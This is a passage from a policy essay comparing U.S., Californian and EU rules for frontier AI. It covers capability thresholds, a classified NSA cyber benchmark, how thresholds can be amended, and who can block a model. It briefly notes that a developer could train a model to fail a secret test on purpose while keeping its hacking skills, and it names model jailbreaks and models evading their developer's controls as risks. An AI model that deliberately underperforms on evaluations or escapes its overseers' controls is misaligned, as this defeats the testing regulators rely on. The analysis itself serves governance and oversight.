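SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave developers to choose their own capability levels, so the quality of company thresholds matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

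Numerical thresholds were among the weak points. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative measures of when a model becomes dangerous, meaning they had barely addressed the subject. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick the model into giving forbidden answers.

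OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the few exceptions. A model reaches it by causing one generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the disagreement would be about something measurable.

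The ratings cover only what companies promise in these documents, so a company with careful private practices could score badly. But a regulator or court would also have to start with the written commitments. The scoring involves judgment, and the raters' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write one of the frameworks. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework they rated.

A numerical threshold is also of little use if the company can remove it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a law that let a company choose its own trigger would have to guard against that possibility. It could require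 the company to apply the thresholds in force when training began.

Companies' proposals for legislation can be just as vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for describing its override of state laws in far more detail than its measurement methods or threshold definitions. If Congress passed a law like that, an agency would have to supply the missing definitions later, with much less public attention.

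### The classified cyber benchmark

The federal government has begun to build its own capability trigger, but in secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3(a) directs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

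*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The agencies had until 1 August to work out the benchmark and the threshold. The report warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. If they leaked, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then score well by repeating memorized answers. Realistic questions could also reveal unrepaired flaws in software that hospitals or power companies use, or show foreign governments which attacks the NSA knows how to carry out. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact.

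But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing if the test drifts from its purpose. The NSA could lower the pass mark to cover more models, or apply it strictly to one developer and loosely to another. It could add questions about running fake social media accounts and call that a cyber capability, much as CISA's director stretched "infrastructure" to include what people think. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can also decide who knows enough to object. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for years under a secret interpretation of the word "relevant", which is a reason not to rely on its assurance alone. For now, the designation matters mainly for a voluntary scheme. A later law could attach duties or a blocking power to it by referring to covered frontier models, and Congress would be adopting a definition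 that the public had never seen.

A test can also drift without anyone intending it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures degrade once people optimise for them, and that replacing each degraded benchmark with a better one treats a general problem as a series of local faults. It calls for oversight systems that can detect when their own measures are becoming less accurate. Keeping a test secret slows this decay but doesn't prevent it, because developers can still train for the general skills they expect the test to cover.

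The NSA could publish a good deal without revealing any questions:

- the broad subjects of the test, such as finding software flaws or breaking into networks, and the share of questions on each;
- the pass mark, the scoring method, and the date and reason for every change to either;
- the number of models tested and the number designated, with the names of the designated models once they are public;
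- a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a question;
- the scores of a few old, publicly available models on every new version.

The last item would be the most useful for detecting drift. If an old model scored 40% on the spring version and 65% on the autumn version, the test would have become easier, and a pass mark kept at 70% would cover weaker models than before. The fingerprint would let an inspector or judge confirm later that the NSA had used the same questions for two rival companies. The NSA could also release old questions after the software companies had fixed the flaws those questions describe.

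Publishing the pass mark might lead a developer to aim for a score just below it. That would be hard to do without seeing the questions, and the NSA could retest any model that scored within a few points of the mark.

These figures would not show whether the questions concern cyberattacks, so the act should let a small group of reviewers with security clearances read the whole test and state publicly whether any question falls outside the listed risk. The opposition party in Congress should choose some of the reviewers.

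## Controlling how the scope can be changed

Some of the dangers and triggers a legislature writes into an act will need changing. A fixed scope becomes outdated, as the speed limits on exported supercomputers repeatedly did. A flexible scope can keep up, but an official who can add a new kind of virus test may also be able to add a test for "divisive" answers. An act can be more flexible about some things than others, and the rules that exist or are under discussion in 2026 differ mainly in what they let officials change on their own.

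### Four sets of amendment rules

| Rules | Who can change the coverage thresholds | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Criteria, published reasons, 180 days' delay |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | Either | A vote, after yearly expert recommendations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | Parliament or Council can object |
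| Anthropic's proposal | Unsettled; an agency reviews them yearly | Either | Safeguards not yet specified |

Section 3(f) of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending figures by regulation. Each figure should separate developers whose work presents catastrophic risk from those whose work does not. The Under Secretary must consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, training costs, and inflation. The Under Secretary must also review the figures at least every two years and publish each decision and the reasons for it. A change takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation is published.

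These are sensible rules for changing a number, but they contain a contradiction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to *lower* a compute threshold, but the review may only decide "whether an increase is warranted". Section 3(f) also refers to the definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. A court could probably work out which definitions Congress meant, but the rules for changing a threshold should not contain such a mistake.

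An official who can raise thresholds can also use that power to favour a particular company. Suppose one company has spent $12 billion on AI development over three years and its rival has spent $20 billion. If the Under Secretary raised the top tier's spending figure from $10 billion to $15 billion, only the rival would still need a licensed evaluator. Having to publish reasons makes such favouritism harder to disguise, and the delay gives the rival time to go to court.

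The bill sets looser limits on what information covered developers must provide. The Under Secretary can issue regulations requiring "any additional information" in incident reports, and the bill doesn't require that information to concern catastrophic risk. Congress should add that limit.

SB 53 leaves every change of scope to the legislature. From 1 January 2027, according to AGORA's copy of the act, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the act covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill let the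 state's attorney general redefine covered developers by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections.

This is the strongest of the four against mission creep, but the legislature does not have to read the recommendations or vote on them. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Under Secretary then raised the federal threshold, the department might have to recommend that California raise its own.

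The Commission has much more freedom. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators have authorised it to write. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* sets out the limits. Parliament or the Council of member governments can stop a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes it.

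Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk and rewrite the criteria for doing so. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category. If this is right, the Commission can change the numerical threshold, the criteria and, to some extent, the meaning of systemic risk without needing a vote in Parliament.

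So far the Commission has been too slow, rather than too eager, to use its power to update the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which reflected the technology of 2023. Experts and governments had asked for it to be updated, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

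An American law can't copy the European right to object, because *INS v. Chadha* rules out a veto by Congress that never goes to the president. The nearest lawful equivalent is a rule that changes take effect only after Congress passes an ordinary act approving them.

Anthropic proposes that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society. It wants "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion but doesn't describe them for this purpose. It also expects the list of covered risks to need adjusting, without saying who should adjust it. Since Anthropic would itself be a covered developer, Congress should settle both points in the statute.

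### What happens to a threshold that can only rise

Suppose the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus takes 10^27 operations to train, ten times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs a third as much computation for the same ability. The rate is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. After *t* years, the computation needed is

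10^27 ÷ 3^t

This falls to 10^26 when 3^t = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years.

| Years after the first such model | Operations needed | Covered at 10^26 | Covered if officials raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | No |

At this rate, each tripling of the threshold makes the model fall outside the act one year sooner. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the model would fall outside the act after 3.3 years, and if it rose tenfold each year, after one. At the original rate, an ability that first appeared at 2 × 10^26 operations would be outside the act in under eight months.

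In the first year, only a few rich companies could build such a model, and the government would know all of them. By the third year, building it would take one twenty-seventh of the computation, so many more developers could afford it, but the act would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, dozens of harmless models might have passed 10^26 operations. An Under Secretary who saw their developers filing pointless reports would have a good reason to raise the threshold, but no power to deal with the dangerous models below it.

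State law would not cover developers below the threshold, because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing rules about catastrophic risk on developers of *any* AI model. The bill would largely stop California from extending SB 53 to smaller developers.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no time limit on overriding state AI laws. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. That earlier proposal would have overridden state laws for only three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Under that limit, states in the example could have stepped in about eleven months after the model escaped.

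There is still a case for the one-way rule. An official who could lower the threshold without limit could bring in a university, a charity or a small company whose chatbot had annoyed the president. Congress can still lower the threshold by amending the act, and if people can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, regulating the next one may achieve little. But the rule lets officials correct a threshold that is too low and not one that is too high, so mistakes of the second kind accumulate. It would be better to let officials lower the threshold through a stricter process than the one for raising it.

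### Two lists that have stayed narrow

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers and the government screens its staff. Congress ordered the first version in 1996, after a white supremacist obtained plague bacteria by mail order. A 2002 law extended the controls from shipping to possession and required a review of the list at least every two years. When deciding whether to list an agent that causes human disease, the health secretary must consider how badly it harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines work.

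Officials have changed the list in both directions, by regulation:

- In 2005 they added the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had just reconstructed.
- In 2012 they added the SARS virus and two recently discovered viruses that cause severe bleeding. They removed several agents, including the fungus behind valley fever, which infects many people in the American Southwest naturally.
- In 2021 they added laboratory-made combinations of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses.
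- In a rule published in December 2024 they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock, partly because the controls were obstructing vaccine research.

The additions of 2005 and 2021 took effect immediately, with public comment afterwards, but ordinary changes were slow. SARS appeared in 2003, and officials added it to the list nine years later. They proposed removing the *Brucella* species in 2016 but later decided to keep them. A duty to review the list doesn't ensure that officials will act on what they find.

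The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has three schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a prohibited purpose, whether or not a schedule lists it.

The treaty also has different procedures for changing its rules and its lists. An amendment to the main articles fails if a single member votes against it. For a technical change to the schedules, the treaty's executive council makes a recommendation, which succeeds if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of the approval.

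Members changed the schedules for the first time in November 2019. In March 2018, attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and the schedules did not list Novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed some additions and Russia proposed others. The conference adopted four new entries by consensus, covering Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, and removed nothing. The entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The attack still breached the treaty, because the treaty's ban on chemical weapons doesn't depend on the schedules.

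This use of a list is better than the FRONTIER Act's use of its compute threshold. If the schedule is outdated, inspectors miss some information, but under the bill even the emergency power doesn't apply to a model below the threshold.

### Whether the drafting kept them narrow

Neither list has become a means of controlling opinion, but careful drafting may not be the reason. The select agent law lets the health secretary consider "any other criteria" the secretary thinks appropriate, and add agents without a vote in Congress. SB 53's definition is tighter on both points. The chemical treaty's basic ban is also broad, because it depends on what a chemical is intended for.

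The subject matter probably did more to keep these lists narrow. Listing a microbe that causes mild colds suppresses no political opinion, so a president gains nothing by doing it. Each addition burdens scientists and chemical companies, who know enough to challenge a weak case. Anyone with the right equipment can check whether a flask contains a listed substance.

American drug law also has schedules, written criteria and scientific reviews, but millions of people use drugs and voters have strong feelings about those who do. Cannabis spent more than fifty years in the strictest category, which is supposed to be for drugs with no accepted medical use, even though most states had come to allow patients to use it. This one contrast isn't proof, but it suggests that a list stays technical more easily when few people care what is on it.

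Precise lists still mattered in at least one political case. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an artist and critic of the biotechnology industry, after police found bacteria and laboratory equipment in his home. The bacteria were harmless and not on the select agent list. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The list did not prevent four years of prosecution, but because of it the government could not bring the more serious charge of possessing a listed agent.

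The drafter can't rely on the subject of AI to keep the mandate narrow. In this respect, an AI model is closer to a drug than to a microbe, and in one way it is worse than either, because the same model that might explain a virus also writes about the president. Requiring a test of a physical task, such as growing a harmless virus, would at least give officials a physical result to check.

### Separate rules for numbers and categories

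Evidence can answer the technical question of whether a threshold of 10^26 operations still picks out the right models. Adding a category of catastrophe, such as persuasion, is a different kind of decision because it depends on what the state is for, so only a legislature should make it.

The EU's legislators made one such decision themselves in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act. They used ordinary legislation to ban AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They also wrote fixed start dates for certain obligations into the act, rejecting a proposal to let a Commission decision determine when those obligations began.

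The harm floor, the list of mechanisms and the exclusion clauses should all change only by statute. Although the harm floor is a number, it helps determine the scope, just as the categories do. If an official could cut the casualty floor in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 people to five, an ordinary house fire could meet the definition.

For the compute threshold, an act could let the regulator raise it as the FRONTIER Act does, and lower it under stricter conditions:

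- The regulator must publish a test result showing that a model below the threshold has a listed ability.
- It may cut the threshold to no less than a third of its current level in any year, and never below 10^25.
- Newly covered developers must test their models and report the results. Nobody may restrict a model merely because its computation exceeds the new threshold.
- The cut lapses after 18 months unless Congress confirms it.

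With efficiency tripling each year, the yearly limit lets the threshold fall as fast as the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If Congress confirmed each cut, the threshold could fall to the floor of 10^25, which would keep the model in the example covered for about 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Congress would then have to decide whether to go lower, and could use four years of test results to do so.

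A weakness of the first condition is that developers below the threshold have no duty to test. The regulator would need evidence from voluntary tests, tests of models anyone can download, or outside scientists with a right to raise an alert. An official might also pick a test likely to justify the cut, so the developer should be able to challenge the result before the cut takes effect.

### What should expire

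The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause for the scheme as a whole, although its emergency orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them. Putting an expiry date on the whole scheme would be a mistake, because it could lapse while Congress was quarrelling over something else, and developers could then stop reporting stolen models and escaped systems. The 2026 fight over renewing foreign surveillance powers shows that this could realistically happen. Every faction could also use the deadline as a bargaining chip.

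Duties to test, publish and report do little harm if they last too long, so they could be permanent. The power to block models, any lowered threshold, and any federal ban on state laws should expire, because officials could abuse them. A time limit on the ban would also protect safety, since states could then act if federal thresholds had become outdated.

The blocking power could expire separately for each category. After four years, Congress might renew it for biological weapons, where tests had found dangerous models, and let it lapse for a category where tests had never found any. A single vote on all the categories would make this harder, because few members would vote against protection from bioweapons to remove a category they disliked.

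The deadline would be better set for the autumn of a year without a federal election. In the weeks after an election, departing members could end up deciding the matter, and just before one, campaign slogans could dominate the debate. The act should also make the delegation lapse by default, unlike the EU's, which continues if no one acts.

### A fast track for new dangers

If only Congress can add a category, it needs to be able to do so quickly. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. He wanted the committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes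 to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Proposing new language in an open bill is the right way to extend a mandate, but it doesn't guarantee a vote.

Under the "fast track" procedure that began in 1974, Congress agreed to vote on certain trade agreements within a fixed period and without amendments. An AI act could use a similar procedure when the testing office publishes evidence of a new danger. The office would send Congress a definition of the danger and the test that detects it. Committees would have 30 days to hold hearings, and both chambers would have to vote within 90. The bill could contain only this definition and test, so nobody could add a clause about misinformation or attach the bill to the defence budget. Each chamber can change its own rules, so the deadline would create a strong expectation of a vote but could not legally guarantee one.

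Changing the law quickly is also risky, as Russia showed when it passed its protest-blocking law in three days. The procedure should therefore guarantee a vote without making a bill easier to pass, and it should cover only dangers that meet the act's existing minimum for deaths, injuries or damage.

While Congress deliberates, the office could require developers to test for the new danger and report what they find, but it could not block a model because of that danger. This temporary duty should end after a year if Congress does nothing. Drug law suggests Congress may well keep it. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration placed a whole class of substances related to fentanyl under the strictest controls for two years. Congress extended the measure repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Congress made that decision openly, but by then the controls had been in place for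 seven years and removing them would have looked reckless.

Automated AI research would be a good first test of the fast track. A model that could improve other models with little human help might hasten every listed danger, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act lists automated research as a mechanism, because research does not directly kill anyone. Anthropic includes it as a fourth risk category, limited to work in key fields that could accelerate or worsen the other three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

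That limit is worth copying. A category defined only as "automated research" could cover the coding assistants that millions of programmers use, and an official could call almost any capable model a research tool. The new category could instead cover "a model able to carry out most of the work of developing a more capable model without human direction, where this materially increases another listed risk". The testing office would have to show that a model meets both parts of this definition, by measuring how much research it can do alone and by naming the weapon, attack or loss of control that this ability makes more likely.

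## Assigning and limiting the power to block a model

An official can misuse a law that has a precise definition and a sound test by deciding alone that a model has failed. Somebody has to test the model, decide whether the result breaks a rule, order a remedy and review the order, and the law has to limit how long each step takes. If one politician controls most of these steps, the definition gives no protection until a court intervenes, which may be too late.

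### Three designs

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to block a model. Anthropic's June framework offers Congress a list of powers and safeguards to combine. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to block a model, and that the department would have to persuade a federal court.

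| Step | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June options | Leaked October bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest companies | The developer and an independent evaluator | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who finds a violation | The Secretary | An agency, from a list of four | A federal court |
| Who orders the remedy | The Secretary | The agency or a court | A federal court |
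| Who reviews it | A federal court, once the order is final | A court, on a fast timetable | The court decides from the start |
| How fast a model can come down | At once | At once, if Congress allows provisional remedies | When the court rules |

OpenAI's proposed federal framework is harder to compare because it defines its thresholds so loosely that a judge reviewing an order would have little to apply.

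### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce. The evaluator sees unredacted documents, reports at least every six months, and must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. Because the bill also makes evaluators immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, the threat of losing the licence is their main incentive to be careful.

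The licence also gives the Under Secretary leverage over evaluators. One ground for revoking it is that new technology has made the evaluator's methods obsolete, which is nearly always arguable. If an evaluator cleared a company the president disliked and then lost its licence, other evaluators would see the risk of doing the same. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and Congress could require a panel's agreement before any revocation.

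The leaked bill avoids this problem by having no licences, but that creates another. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The bill would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result, but the developer could still replace that evaluator with a more lenient one next time.

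There is good evidence that this happens and that a different payment system can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of these factories, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

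A reading from a chimney is easier to repeat than a judgment about a model, so the effect on AI evaluators might be smaller. The experiment still supports two suggestions in Anthropic's June framework, a common industry fund and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield sees competition between private regulators as an advantage. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, summarises her argument in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. She argues that the public, through its representatives, should decide democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate. Private bodies under government oversight should then compete to find the best technical ways to stay within that limit, so that methods improve as the technology changes. Competition could also make political control harder, because an official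 who wanted a particular finding would have to pressure several organisations.

The government still has to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and catastrophes are too rare to show the difference. Suppose a careful evaluator's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one's clients have a 2% chance. The careful evaluator would have about a 98% chance of a clean record over five years (0.995^5), and the careless one about a 90% chance (0.98^5). The government would learn very little from five years of results, but developers would soon know which evaluator was easier to satisfy. The government therefore needs its own testers to repeat a sample of each evaluator's work.

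### Whether a narrow agency stays narrow

Using government testers carries its own risk, which Ball described while SB 1047 was before California's legislature. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* starts by assuming that within ten or twenty years AI will threaten the interests of powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups will be able to pressure regulators.

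Ball then imagines a small agency whose only job is to prevent AI catastrophes. If none seems likely, its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The agency has no authority over bias or curricula, but it regulates the models the parents use, and the legislators who set its budget want help. So its staff reread the developer's safety paperwork and decide that the assurances in it aren't quite reasonable. They send a subpoena or sue, and the legislature rewards the agency with wider powers.

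In this story, a vague safety duty gives the agency a pretext, so it doesn't need a new category of harm. A closed list of dangers is therefore not enough if officials can punish a developer for inadequate paperwork whenever they like.

Events have partly supported Ball. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department's testing office to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September, the office published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered hacking and security and measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Less than two years after the government created it as a safety institute, the office was grading models on their political answers, although it had no power to block them and buyers have good reason to want this information.

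However, the instruction came from the White House, not from idle staff. Ministers moved Britain's AI Safety Institute in the opposite direction in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These two cases suggest that politicians influence an office's choice of subjects more than idle staff do, so a drafter should concentrate on what ministers may tell it to test.

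A reader who shared Ball's concerns commented on the essay that having no agency could be worse, since politicians would respond to the next scandal with a broader law written in a panic. The government's sudden use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that officials can improvise without an agency. That month, Ball called for Congress to pass a law restraining both companies and the government. He used the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of how procedure restrains officials, though he wasn't proposing an "FDA for AI". The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons in its statute, must explain the rejection in writing, and faces appeals within the agency and in court.

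Ball thinks politics is well suited to deciding whether a company has treated its users fairly, but badly suited to judging the severity of a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards. This is a useful way to divide the work between Congress, which can decide which dangers matter, and people with technical knowledge, who can decide whether a model presents one.

### Who can overrule the experts

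Even the FDA's procedures can fail when a politician has the final word. In 2011 the agency concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Health secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the agency less than a year before a presidential election. In April 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

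The FRONTIER Act would allow the same thing. Before blocking a model, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment.

The traditional American way to keep politicians out of such decisions is an independent commission whose members the president can't dismiss over policy. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president may remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds.

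Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A removal clause may therefore offer little protection in practice, because a commissioner can be out of office long before a court rules on the dismissal. A drafter should assume that a president can remove whoever runs the agency.

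The case doesn't affect the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president could always dismiss, but it makes a commission a poor substitute. Judges, who serve for life, can still provide some independence, as can evaluators who don't depend on one official for their income. The act could also make an order invalid without a written technical finding. A president might replace an expert who refused to sign one, but outsiders could still check the replacement's finding if it had to rest on a published test.

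### Forty-five days without a judge

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order from the Secretary takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary may choose an officer to conduct the hearing and must decide within 30 days of the request.

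A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times on new findings. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator can go to prison for ten years.

The bill has some good protections. Each order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and the Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary may limit an order to certain users or uses, but the bill doesn't require the narrowest restriction that would work.

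The main problem is that courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. Suppose the Secretary suspends a chatbot on 2 October 2028 and the developer requests a hearing the same day. If the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the order could last another seven days, until 8 November, the day after the presidential election. The Secretary could then let it lapse, and no court would review it under the bill. The public might not learn the reasons either, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days.

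The bill makes an exception for claims that the section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a developer's claim that a particular order punished its political speech.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a decision. The model stays off the market until the court rules, unless the judge orders otherwise. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion. Under that standard, the judge mainly checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, so an order based on weak evidence could be upheld.

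### Limiting the agency to listed violations

Anthropic's June options would take away much of this discretion. Under one of them, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could seek a remedy only for one of four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
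- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place.

The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

This would stop an official from blocking a model just by declaring it dangerous, but two of the violations still leave room for abuse because somebody has to judge whether an evaluator was qualified enough or had enough time. A hostile official could reject every evaluator that cleared a disfavoured company. Licensing evaluators and setting minimum testing periods would reduce this discretion. The agency would also be unable to act on a serious risk found by its own scientists if the developer and a friendly evaluator had both missed it.

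Another option would require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. The agency could not favour or penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to the listed risks or the model's evaluation record. This rule would protect well against political targeting, but a developer can't prove unequal treatment without knowing its rivals' test results. The act should let a judge read those results in private and compare them.

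### The leaked bill and its critics

The October draft made court enforcement compulsory. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft took its minimum level of harm from California's law. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, as Hashim reports, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

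Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. This is a serious flaw, but adding one sentence would fix it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the draft is too rigid. Under it, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, even though the bill would override many state safety laws. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

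Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody uses it when it is needed. He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace risks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He added that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He thinks the model should come down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He still takes abuse of the blocking power seriously, especially through threats.

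The argument has affected other legislation. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold.

### What film censorship law requires

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state conceded that the board would have approved it. An exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court himself, and in one earlier case the court process had taken months.

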